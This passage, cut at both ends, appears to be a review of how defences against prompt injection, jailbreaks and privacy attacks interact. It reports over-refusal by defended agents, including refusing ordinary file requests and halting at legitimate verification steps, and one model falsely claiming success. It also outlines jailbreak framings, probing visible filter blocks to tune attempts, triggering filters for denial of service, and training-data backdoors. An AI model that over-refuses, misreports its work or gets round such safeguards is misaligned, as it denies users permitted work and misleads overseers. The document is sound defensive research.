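| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Li and Zhao conclude that defence training damages an agent's basic competence, and that early failures repeat until the agent runs out of steps. They report in the abstract that defended models ran out of steps on 99% of tasks, compared with 13% for undefended ones. However, the 99% is for Mistral with SecAlign, while the 13% is for undefended Llama-3. SecAlign raised the rate from 49.5% to 99% on Mistral and from 13.4% to 36.1% on Llama-3. Both increases are large, but smaller than the abstract's comparison suggests.

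Li and Zhao also trained their own version of SecAlign instead of using the original method. In their sample training pair, the user asks for the contents of a file that contains an injected command, and the preferred response refuses to execute the command and doesn't list the contents. The original method would prefer a response that lists them. A model trained to refuse in such cases might well start refusing ordinary file requests, and this version refused at the first step in nearly half of all tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence about the original SecAlign, although its developers measured a drop even larger than Llama-3's on their own 70B model.

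It is also unclear what "completed" means. Li and Zhao define it as finishing with a correct result, but for every model, the completed tasks and those that ran out of steps add up to 100%, leaving none that ended with a wrong answer. They write in their appendix that the agent software counts a wrong final answer as completion, so the table may show how often agents finished, whether or not the answer was correct. This would explain how an undefended 8B model could score 86.6% when Chen and colleagues measured 59.8% for a 70B model on the same benchmark.

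StruQ's results on Llama-3 support the same conclusion. The model failed at the first step in 77% of tasks but completed 80% of all tasks, so most early failures can't have been permanent. It produced a usable first step in only 22 of the 97 tasks, yet it finished 40 within two steps. At least 18 of those 40 must have ended right after a failed first step, apparently without using a tool successfully. Either the answers in those tasks were wrong and StruQ did more damage than the completion rate shows, or they were right and the test of the first step was too strict.

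Li and Zhao also gave each tool output a 30% chance of containing added attack-like phrases, so the tasks were not entirely harmless. This doesn't affect the first step, because the agent has not yet seen a tool output. A second run without the phrases would have shown how much of the later failure they caused.

Meta SecAlign is the only defence in the study that Li and Zhao took ready-made from its developers. It completed one fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks than Llama-3-8B, a loss of one percentage point. Even this small loss is uncertain, because Meta SecAlign is built on a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. It completed 89.7% of tasks when Li and Zhao put tool outputs in the data field, as its developers intended.

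### Did the defence make jailbreaks easier?

Li and Zhao also reported what would be a conflict in the sense used for chips. They gave the models 289 adversarial prompts, many of which disguise a harmful request as fiction or hide it in an encoding. These are jailbreak techniques, whereas the defences target prompt injection. Undefended Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of the prompts, but the StruQ version refused only 37.4% and the SecAlign version 26.7%.

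Most of this drop may come from how Li and Zhao chose the prompts. They started with 1,000 and kept 160 because an undefended model refused them and a defended one complied. They kept the other 129 because these got past several defended models. Selecting prompts this way can make two models with the same refusal rate look different. Suppose each model refuses 800 of 1,000 prompts, but not the same 800. If a researcher keeps only the prompts that the first model refused and the second answered, the first refuses 100% of them and the second 0%.

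The refusal counts fit this explanation. Undefended Llama-3 refused about 239 of the 289 prompts, and the SecAlign version refused about 77. The difference, 162, is almost exactly the number of prompts chosen because a defended model did worse on them. Li and Zhao say the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not how often they occur.

Their figures for Meta SecAlign are more informative. They report that it wrongly refused 0.2% of harmless prompts. This fits the full set of 1,000 prompts, half of them harmless, but not the selected set, which has only 61 harmless prompts, so a single refusal would be 1.6%. On the full set, undefended Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.6% of adversarial prompts and Meta SecAlign refused 68.0%, so the share that succeeded rose from 20.4% to 32.0%. With 500 adversarial prompts, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

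This is the study's best evidence of a conflict. Meta SecAlign's training examples contain no harmful requests, and the preferred response always carries out the user's instruction, so training on many such examples could plausibly weaken a model's tendency to refuse. Meta SecAlign's developers treated jailbreaks as outside the scope of their work.

However, the adversarial prompts mix different threats. One is a request to delete a user's account, presented as part of a software test. Li and Zhao count compliance as a failure, but a model trained to respect the user's authority should probably comply when the request comes from the user. A cleaner test would use only requests that are harmful whoever makes them.

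When Li and Zhao put the same prompts in the data field, Meta SecAlign refused 79.6% of them, the same rate as the undefended model. This result is weak evidence about prompt injection because the user's message instructed the model to process the request that followed, which gave the data an authority it would not normally have.

The defence marks all outside material as data, whether harmful or not, so developers don't have to identify an attack before putting it in the data field, as critics also object. An agent can usually distinguish the user's text from a tool's output. The objection does apply when users paste a stranger's text into their own message.

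Li and Zhao attribute all these failures to surface cues. They and others had identified three such cues in an earlier study: the position of an instruction, certain trigger words and the subject of the text. In the new study, their SecAlign version of Llama-3 refused 14 of 31 harmless prompts that combined words such as "bypass" with a security topic, but only 1 of 30 that used such words in other technical contexts. Meta SecAlign stopped 97.2% of the attacks that tried to remove the model's restrictions, but only 46.6% of plainly worded harmful requests. The study gives no matching figures for the undefended model, so the gap between these two rates could also come from Llama's original safety training.

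### When a tool output contains a necessary step

Position and trigger words are fairly easy to vary in training data. It is harder to teach a model which instructions in a tool output to follow. A website may require a verification code, or an error message may give the correct file to use. The user hasn't mentioned these steps, but the model must take them to complete the task.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) showed that defended models sometimes stop at such a step. In one task, the user asked an agent to change a password, and a tool sent a verification code to an inbox the agent could read. The undefended model read the code and finished the task. The defended model asked the user for the code, although it was instructed to complete the task without help.

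Dhouib and colleagues describe seven such tasks for Gemma-4-12B, a Google model. A version trained with Meta SecAlign's method failed to finish four of them, and one trained by ordinary fine-tuning finished none, though it sometimes claimed success. They present these as examples, not as an estimate of how often the problem occurs. They suggest the cause is an imbalance in the training. The model sees many examples in which following a tool output is wrong and very few in which it is right, so it can learn to use tool outputs for information but not for guidance.

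The method, RAISED, addresses this in two stages. First, the undefended model invents tasks that require following legitimate guidance from a tool, solves them, and writes injections to insert into the tool outputs. In the second stage, called self-distillation, a copy of the model learns to respond to the text with the injection as the original did to the text without it. Half of the training examples contain no injection, so the copy also learns to keep its ordinary behaviour.

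Self-distillation matches the original's probabilities for every next word or word fragment, whereas preference training only compares whole responses. Suppose that, after the code arrives, the original gives a 90% probability to reading it, 8% to asking the user and 2% to anything else. If the copy gives 60%, 38% and 2%, the training penalty is

0.90 × ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.08 × ln(0.08/0.38) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.02) ≈ 0.24

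The penalty is zero only if all the probabilities match. Dhouib and colleagues used the same measure to test how far training had shifted the model on 500 ordinary questions. After training on the same examples, the average was 0.001 for self-distillation, 0.029 for preference training and 0.044 for ordinary fine-tuning.

They then compared RAISED with Meta SecAlign's method on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tool outputs more often contain helpful instructions. Nemotron is a model from the chip company Nvidia.

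| Model and benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, AgentDojo | None | 84.5% | 39.5% |
| | Meta SecAlign method | 77.3% | 1.1% |
| | RAISED | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| Gemma, AgentDyn | None | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| | Meta SecAlign method | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| | RAISED | 60.0% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron, AgentDojo | None | 48.5% | 11.7% |
| | Meta SecAlign method | 50.2% | 4.0% |
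| | RAISED | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| Nemotron, AgentDyn | None | 25.0% | 17.6% |
| | Meta SecAlign method | 22.2% | 7.8% |
| | RAISED | 25.0% | 1.9% |

RAISED reduced Gemma's performance loss from defence training from about 7 percentage points to 1 on AgentDojo, and from 16 to less than 2 on AgentDyn. Nemotron had little loss to reduce. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, lost no performance on either benchmark with Meta SecAlign's method, so the loss from defence training depends heavily on the model.

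Self-distillation accounts for only part of the improvement. Dhouib and colleagues also trained Gemma with each combination of training method and data, and measured the AgentDyn tasks it completed:

| Training data | Preference training | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tool-use examples | 48.6% | 55.5% |
| Tasks the model invented | 55.6% | 60.0% |

Changing the data helped about as much as changing the method. When they stopped steering the model towards tasks with legitimate guidance, the last figure fell from 60.0% to 56.7%. These gaps are not much larger than the variation between training runs, but their direction supports the explanation. Examples of guidance that the model should follow are probably an important part of the remedy.

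Preference training can also lower a model's scores on other tasks if it goes on for too long. When Dhouib and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for Nemotron with Meta SecAlign's method, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on MBPP, a test of short programming problems, fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. Its score on another programming test, HumanEval, rose slightly, so the training may have disrupted how the model presents its answers to MBPP more than its ability to program.

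All of RAISED's security results are for fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the defended model. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, but for most models and defences the search never found a successful attempt that it could build on. They rightly don't treat that failure as evidence of security.

### Warnings and filters that made hijacking more common

Operators can also add defences without retraining the model. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, a study from April, tested six of these on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They counted how often an agent carried out the attacker's instruction, over 576 runs for each defence. For Qwen-3-14B, the most resistant of their nine models, every added defence made the result worse:

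| Added defence | Agent hijacked |
|---|---|
| None | 81.9% |
| Repeating the user's task after outside text | 83.0% |
| A second model as judge | 83.9% |
| A warning in the prompt | 86.3% |
| A keyword filter | 86.5% |
| Rewording outside text | 86.8% |
| Marking outside text ("spotlighting") | 88.7% |

The defences raised the risk they were meant to reduce, so this is not a countermeasure interaction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the additions distract the model. A marker or warning might also draw attention to the injected instruction, but the study doesn't test either explanation.

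The smallest increases could easily be chance, since differences of up to about four percentage points would not be unusual with 576 independent runs per row. The increase for spotlighting is larger, but the runs reuse the same 16 user tasks, so they are not fully independent. All six comparisons also share one baseline, so an unusually good result without a defence would make every defence look harmful.

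On Qwen-2.5-14B, all six defences also raised the rate, from 97.4% to between 98.4% and 100%. Mistral-7B's rate was already 99.7% without a defence, which left almost no room for an increase.

Dhouib and colleagues also found that the effect of spotlighting depended on the model. On AgentDojo, spotlighting raised attack success from 39.5% to 43.9% for Gemma, hardly changed it for Nemotron and lowered it from 5.8% to 0.9% for Qwen3.8-27B. An operator can't assume that a prompt that protects one model will protect another.

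Their results for a filter, Prompt Guard 2, show a different problem. This small model scans tool outputs for injections and replaces any suspicious output with a notice that it has removed the data. For Gemma on AgentDojo, the filter cut attack success from 39.5% to 16.1% and did not reduce task completion when there was no attack. Under attack, though, the agent completed only 42.9% of its tasks, down from 64.0% without the filter. The filter removes useful information along with the injection, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent does better against the defended system. For that attacker, the filter is a conflict, much like a chip that disables itself after too many faults.

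Zhu and colleagues propose a detector that reads the model's internal activity just after a tool output arrives. It caught 97% of hijacked Qwen-3-14B runs with a 5% false-alarm rate. They trained and tested it on runs from the same set of attacks, so its performance against unfamiliar ones is unknown. An operator who used it to halt the agent would face the same disruption problem as with Prompt Guard.

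### Commercial models

In the Meta-SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two large commercial models from 2025. They put the injections in tool output, where the developers' defences should apply. SEP is a benchmark of simpler text tasks with an instruction hidden in the data.

| Model | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success | SEP attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
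| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8% | 2.3% | 74.6% |
| Meta SecAlign (70B) | 84.5% | 1.9% | 4.0% |

All three models resisted nearly every attack on AgentDojo while completing most of the tasks, so an agent can strongly resist these fixed attacks and still be useful. But the two commercial models followed more than half of the instructions hidden in SEP's text tasks. Their developers may have focused on attacks against agents, which can do more harm. Meta SecAlign was trained on simple text tasks, which may explain why it does so much better on SEP.

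The commercial models may combine defence training with separate filters, and the developers offer no undefended version for comparison. Outside researchers therefore can't measure how much these defences reduce the models' usefulness, or whether they changed how vulnerable the models are to jailbreaks.

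## Jailbreak defences and the harmless requests they block

Any defence against jailbreaks will sometimes block a harmless request. Developers can train the model itself to recognise harmful requests or use a separate classifier, and they often do both.

In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Some of the harmless examples need to look dangerous. If the word "kill" appears only in harmful requests, the model may learn to refuse a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process. Agents trained against prompt injection refused ordinary steps for a similar reason. The mix of examples determines how cautious the model becomes, so developers usually have to retrain it to change how cautious it is.

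A classifier scores how likely the request, the response or both are to be harmful, and blocks the exchange if the score is above a chosen threshold. Checking the request can prevent the model from responding at all, but clever wording can hide the request's purpose. Checking the response makes such disguises less useful because the harmful content has to appear there, but by then the model has already written it. The operator can change the threshold at any time without retraining anything.

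### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Harmful requests are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more wrong blocks than right ones. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. For every harmful request there are 9,999 harmless ones, and it blocks about 50 of those. Even if it catches every harmful request, only about 1 block in 51 is justified.

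Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Here are some invented figures for a million requests, 100 of them harmful:

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High | 37 | 500 |
| Medium | 15 | 5,000 |
| Low | 4 | 30,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 22 more harmful requests but blocks 4,500 more harmless ones, or about 200 for each additional harmful request caught. Lowering it from medium to low blocks about 2,300 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one caught, because the remaining harmful requests look much like ordinary ones.

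Moving a classifier's threshold can't reduce false alarms and missed attacks at the same time, but improving the classifier can. A developer who reports a reduction in only one of these errors may therefore have just moved the threshold.

Attackers can also try again. If the classifier misses 15% of attempts and the attempts are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through. This is a reason to look for patterns of misuse across many requests as well as to judge each one separately.

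For ordinary users, false alarms add up over a long session. If a classifier blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, a programmer whose agent makes 100 such requests has a 39% chance of at least one interruption. The false alarms are also unlikely to be spread evenly across topics. If they all fall on the 1% of harmless requests that concern network security, the classifier blocks half of those, and a security engineer may find the system useless even though the average rate is low.

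The computation that defences add also grows with the length of a task. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that many jailbreak defences run the model repeatedly, call an additional safety model or generate extra text, and that an agent may have to do this at every step. If two classifiers check each step of a 20-step task, the system performs 40 extra checks.

Mia and colleagues tested several defences on two small models against nine jailbreak attacks. The benefit depended heavily on the model and the attack, and some defences made the models substantially slower, less useful and more likely to refuse harmless requests. They recommend measuring what a defence adds to the model's own refusals. If a model already refuses 95 of 100 attacks, a filter can stop at most five more, but the harmless requests it wrongly blocks still add to those the model wrongly refuses.

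They also found that a filter can make the final response safe while the agent's planning, memory or use of tools remains unsafe. A check on the final message comes too late if the agent has already carried out a harmful action.

### A filter that blocks too much on purpose

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately overcautious cybersecurity classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifiers block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger than in any earlier release.

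The margin is meant to limit the damage from jailbreaks. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, dangerous ones score 80 or more, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 20. With a threshold of 70, the jailbreak lets through requests that would have scored between 70 and 90, including some dangerous ones. With a threshold of 30, it lets through only those between 30 and 50, none of which are dangerous. Over-refusal is therefore part of the defence. The margin doesn't help against a jailbreak that lowers every score to almost nothing, which is close to what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak.

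Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on the model. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Access returned on 1 July with an additional classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model could produce the same exploit demonstration. By Anthropic's account, then, the classifier blocks little that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, and it interrupts programmers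 more often.

Another set of safeguards, against using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, was at first invisible to users. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic's developers explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. The company then called its choice the wrong trade-off and made the safeguards visible.

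As in a safe-error attack on a chip, an attacker can learn from each visible block whether an attempt was above or below the threshold, and adjust the next one. Hiding the block removes this feedback, but then honest users can't tell why the answer is worse or whether to rephrase the question.

### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic also offers the model behind Fable to approved organisations under the name Mythos, with fewer restrictions. This provides only part of the comparison missing for other commercial models, because Mythos has safeguards too.

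The latest versions came out on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also describes Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference. The price is the same, but by default Mythos customers must let their data be kept for 30 days for safety monitoring.

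Anthropic has published scores for both products on two tests of AI agents, one in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and the other in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*:

| Version | Test | Fable | Mythos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 (September) | Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding | 55.8% | 60.9% | 5.1 points |
| 5.2 (November) | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, scientific research | 74.6% | 75.3% | 0.7 points |

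Anthropic attributes the gap in the second row to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. But a difference of 0.7 points could just as well be chance, since Anthropic gave a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model when it ran the same test on version 5.1. The two rows also come from different tests, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the safeguards lowered scores less in November than in September.

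The 5.1-point gap probably understates how often the safeguards intervened. When they stopped Fable 5.1 on a cybersecurity task, the task was usually redirected to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could still solve it. Anthropic did not publish how often each model solved the redirected tasks, but if, for example, Mythos would have solved 60% of them and Opus 4.8 solved 35%, a gap of about five points would mean that the safeguards redirected a fifth of all tasks. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes the points as lost on tasks with no cybersecurity in them. If that is right, over-refusal caused the whole gap.

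The earlier Fable 5 scored 42.0% on the same coding test, while Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic's other main line, scored 52.3%. Anthropic says the safeguards probably lowered Fable 5's scores. The company gave no score for Mythos 5 on this test, so the size of the effect is unknown.

These averages also leave out the people whom the safeguards affect most. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic published only scores for Mythos 5.2, such as 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities and 85.1% on designing proteins that bind to a target. The scores show how well Mythos performs for approved organisations, but not how much worse Fable would perform for a biologist or security engineer.

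### Have the false alarms become rarer?

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release Fable 5 without waiting for a more precise one. By September, the safeguards were blocking 85% fewer harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine than at launch, but questions about research and development in the life sciences still went to an Opus model.

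For cybersecurity, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of this drop came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search software for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to prevent, so there would be fewer interventions even if the classifier were no better at recognising harmful requests. The biology figure is easier to interpret because it counts only harmless requests.

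Neither figure came with the share of harmful requests that the classifiers missed, so a higher threshold could explain both. There is some evidence against that. Anthropic stress-tested the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1, commissioned tests from outside organisations, and found no jailbreak of critical severity. In the model's system card, a report on its testing, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable, yet the safeguards caused fewer false alarms than those of Fable 5 at launch. A wider margin on its own would have caused more. Better classifiers or the narrower rules must therefore have made up the difference, but Anthropic's figures don't separate their effects. The safeguards were still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

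The later Claude Opus 5.5 shows why a model and its classifiers need to be measured separately. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model rarely refused harmless requests in the company's standard tests. But Anthropic also temporarily gave its cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin while it worked on their false alarms. A classifier can therefore block a request that the model itself would have answered.

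Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Lower caution would produce both results, whereas a better ability to tell harmless requests from malicious ones would increase help with harmless tasks without reducing refusals of malicious ones.

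### When a stranger can set off the filter

A false alarm normally affects only the person who wrote the request, who can rephrase it. It becomes a security problem when someone else can trigger it. If an agent halts at every suspicious email, an outsider can stop it by sending one, without getting the model to do anything harmful. This attack works only if the filter reads material from outsiders and its alarms interrupt the user's work.

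In a similar case, Dhouib and colleagues found that Prompt Guard 2 made hijacking rarer but disruption more common. The attackers were trying to hijack the agent, though, so the results don't show how much damage someone could do by targeting the filter.

A developer's published false-alarm rate is measured on ordinary requests, so it is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who chooses text that the filter is likely to block. A filter that wrongly stops 1 ordinary message in 2,000 could stop every message an attacker prepares. Chip checks designed for random faults have the same limitation.

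Lowering the threshold for suspicious text to stop jailbreaks probably makes denial of service easier, because more kinds of text then count as suspicious. If so, preventing jailbreaks conflicts with preventing denial of service. An experiment could test for this conflict by giving the same agent the same outside material at several thresholds and counting both the harmful actions and the user's unfinished tasks.

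The harm from flagging a harmless request depends on what happens next. Fable 5 normally hands a flagged request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, who gets an answer from a weaker model instead of no answer. However, on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which an agent operates a computer, Anthropic scored Fable 5.1 zero on every task in which the safeguards intervened.

Handing requests to another model may also carry a risk. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. The fallback model may be easier to attack, in which case setting off the classifier helps the attacker. But the classifier is meant to notice attacks, so most of them would end up on the fallback model even if it were as robust as Fable. Running the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with the classifier switched off would show whether the handover makes them more likely to succeed.

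### Combining two defences in the prompt

Operators who can't train a model or add a classifier often write their defence into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested what happens when an operator combines such instructions with example conversations. Here both defences are against the same threat, and the question is whether one weakens the other.

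They used two kinds of instruction. A role prompt tells the model that it is a safe and harmless assistant, and a task prompt tells it that its task is to give safe answers. To each they added three example conversations, which were either ordinary questions with helpful answers or harmful requests with refusals. They then took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and combined each with six known jailbreak techniques. The table shows the percentage of safe responses:

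| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role + ordinary examples | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + ordinary examples | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
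| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The evidence for the second effect is better. Adding examples to a task prompt lowered the share of safe responses in eight of ten cases, with the largest drop, 21.2 percentage points, in Qwen-7B-Chat. That model and Llama-2 were less safe with a task prompt and ordinary examples than with no defence.

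With a role prompt, adding examples raised the safe share by at most 4.5 points, and examples of refusals lowered it by 13.2 points for Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem before answering. Wang and colleagues report average gains for role prompts of 2.0 points with ordinary examples and 2.2 with refusals. They exclude this model from those averages but include it in their averages for task prompts. Across all five models, the average change for role prompts is +0.1 points with ordinary examples and −0.9 with refusals. Their averages across four test collections are slightly negative for role prompts, at −0.6 and −0.9 points, though the results vary widely.

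They suggest that examples reinforce the role the model has been given but draw its attention away from a task description. They didn't examine the models' internal activity to check this. They argue partly that a role description benefits from coming at the beginning of the text, but as they define the set-up, both kinds of system prompt come before the examples. Their role prompt also includes an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so the two prompts differ less than their names suggest. Testing several wordings of each would show whether the distinction between role and task matters or only the particular sentences they used.

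The experiment also did not test the examples without a system prompt. The examples alone may make some models easier to jailbreak, and a role prompt may simply offset this effect better than a task prompt does. Testing each model with neither defence, with each defence alone, and with both would settle this.

It is also unclear how many harmless requests these prompts block. Wang and colleagues used XSTest, a set of questions meant to reveal over-refusal, and found refusal rates between 34.5% and 83.4% depending on the model. But they combined the questions with jailbreak techniques, so a refusal wasn't necessarily a mistake. They also don't break the rates down by defence. An operator who copies the best combination from the table would still have to test it on ordinary requests.

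## Measuring one defence against safety, fairness and privacy risks

Most tests of defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks measure how well the defence stops the targeted attack and how much less useful it makes the model. Researchers were testing defences for image classifiers against other risks by 2019, and a later study of language models tested each defence against six risks other than the one it targeted.

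### Robust classifiers that reveal their training data

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed too slightly for a person to notice but that a classifier labels wrongly as a result. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to label the changed image correctly.

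This defence affects membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, membership reveals that someone was a patient there. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran membership inference attacks on undefended models and on models trained with six defences against adversarial examples, and found that all six defences raised the risk.

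The attacker's advantage is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50%, so guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100%. The defences raised this advantage to up to 4.5 times its undefended level on a set of face photographs, 3.5 times on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small pictures) and twice on pictures of clothing.

A very simple attack shows where the increase comes from. The attacker guesses that an image was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. If half the images are from the training data, the advantage equals the gap between the model's accuracy on training images and on new ones. For two CIFAR-10 models that Song and colleagues describe, this gives:

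| Model | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Adversarially trained | 99% | 87% | 12% |

Adversarial training is meant to keep the label stable in a small region around every image, but it can enforce this only around the training images. Each training image therefore has more influence on the model, and the model's behaviour on those images differs more from its behaviour on new ones. Song and colleagues also used the model's confidence and its responses to slightly altered images, which probably explains why they found a larger increase than this simple attack would.

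The conflict between robustness and privacy may be avoidable. *DeMem* (2024) describes a change to adversarial training that discourages the model from memorising individual images. On CIFAR-10 and a similar dataset with more classes, the change notably reduced privacy leakage with little loss of robustness.

Model inversion is a more serious privacy attack, in which an attacker with full access to a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct a recognisable picture of someone in its training data. Torp and colleagues found that, for three privacy defences, a model's accuracy on ordinary and adversarial images predicted almost perfectly how much it leaked. They attributed this to robust models relying on features people can see, such as the shape of a face, which a reconstruction can reproduce. But the prediction failed for several newer defences, which seemed to give privacy without any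 loss of robustness.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) attributes much of that failure to weak tests. Adapting the attack raised the share of successful reconstructions against one of the newer defences from 10.5% to 69.2%. The measured success rate also depended on which classifier judged the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained model, a standard classifier recognised the right person in 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained classifier did so in 90.1% of the same pictures.

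With both changes, the fit of the original prediction to the wider set of models rose from 0.32 to 0.74, where 1 is a perfect fit. The typical error was still about 16 percentage points, so robustness is only a rough guide to leakage. The result is a reason to be as wary of apparent synergies as of apparent conflicts, because a defence can appear to improve privacy when the attack used to test it has stopped working properly.

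### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed findings like these, mostly for classifiers. They conjectured that overfitting and memorisation underlie them. A model overfits if it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record:

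memorisation = P(model gives the record's label after training with it) − P(model gives that label after training without it)

Suppose someone has mislabelled a photograph of a cat as a dog. If models trained with the photograph call it a dog 90% of the time and models trained without it do so 5% of the time, its memorisation score is 0.85.

Duddu and colleagues then listed factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, and noted how each one relates to every defence and every risk. If a factor rises with both the defence and the risk, it suggests a conflict. If it rises with one and falls with the other, it suggests a synergy. Applied to adversarial training and membership inference, their list gives:

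| Factor | Relation to adversarial training | Relation to membership inference | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in how the model treats training data and other data | rises | rises | conflict |
| Size of the model | rises | rises | conflict |
| Amount of training data | rises | falls | synergy |
| Number of rare classes in the data | falls | rises | synergy |
| Reliance on features that stay stable across data sets | rises | falls | synergy |
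| Distance of training data from the boundary between classes | rises | falls | synergy |

Four of the six factors point to no conflict, but experiments show one. Duddu and colleagues allow for this by having an expert decide which factor dominates. Here the expert would choose the first factor, because membership inference directly exploits the difference it describes. That choice is reasonable, but someone who didn't know the experimental result could have predicted no conflict.

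They therefore tested two predictions about pairs that nobody had studied. The first was that training a model to treat groups of people equally would make its input data harder to reconstruct. On census records with 10 attributes, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. With 20 or 30 attributes, the defence made no clear difference, which they had also expected.

The second was that explanations of a model's decisions would help an attacker infer general facts about its training data, such as the proportion of women. An attack that used only the explanations usually did better than guessing. But Duddu and colleagues didn't compare it with the best attack on a model that gives no explanations, so the experiment shows that explanations leak information but not that attackers do better with them than without them.

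They note that their framework shows correlations, not causes, and may be incomplete. It also may not cover every way language models fail. For instance, a model trained against prompt injection can learn to ignore whichever instruction comes last, and it can learn this surface cue without memorising any particular example.

### Amulet and the effect of attack strength

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for this kind of testing. It covers eight risks and lets a researcher train a model with a defence against one of them, then attack that model through another. They describe it as the first to evaluate both the intended and unintended effects of defences.

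One of their experiments tested a privacy defence against backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone adds examples to the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The defence was differentially private training, which limits the influence of each training record and adds noise. It is meant to protect individual records, but it might also weaken a backdoor. The model was a version of Llama with three billion parameters, trained on 67,349 records to classify the sentiment of sentences. The table shows how often the backdoor worked:

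| Poisoned records | No defence | Looser privacy setting | Stricter privacy setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
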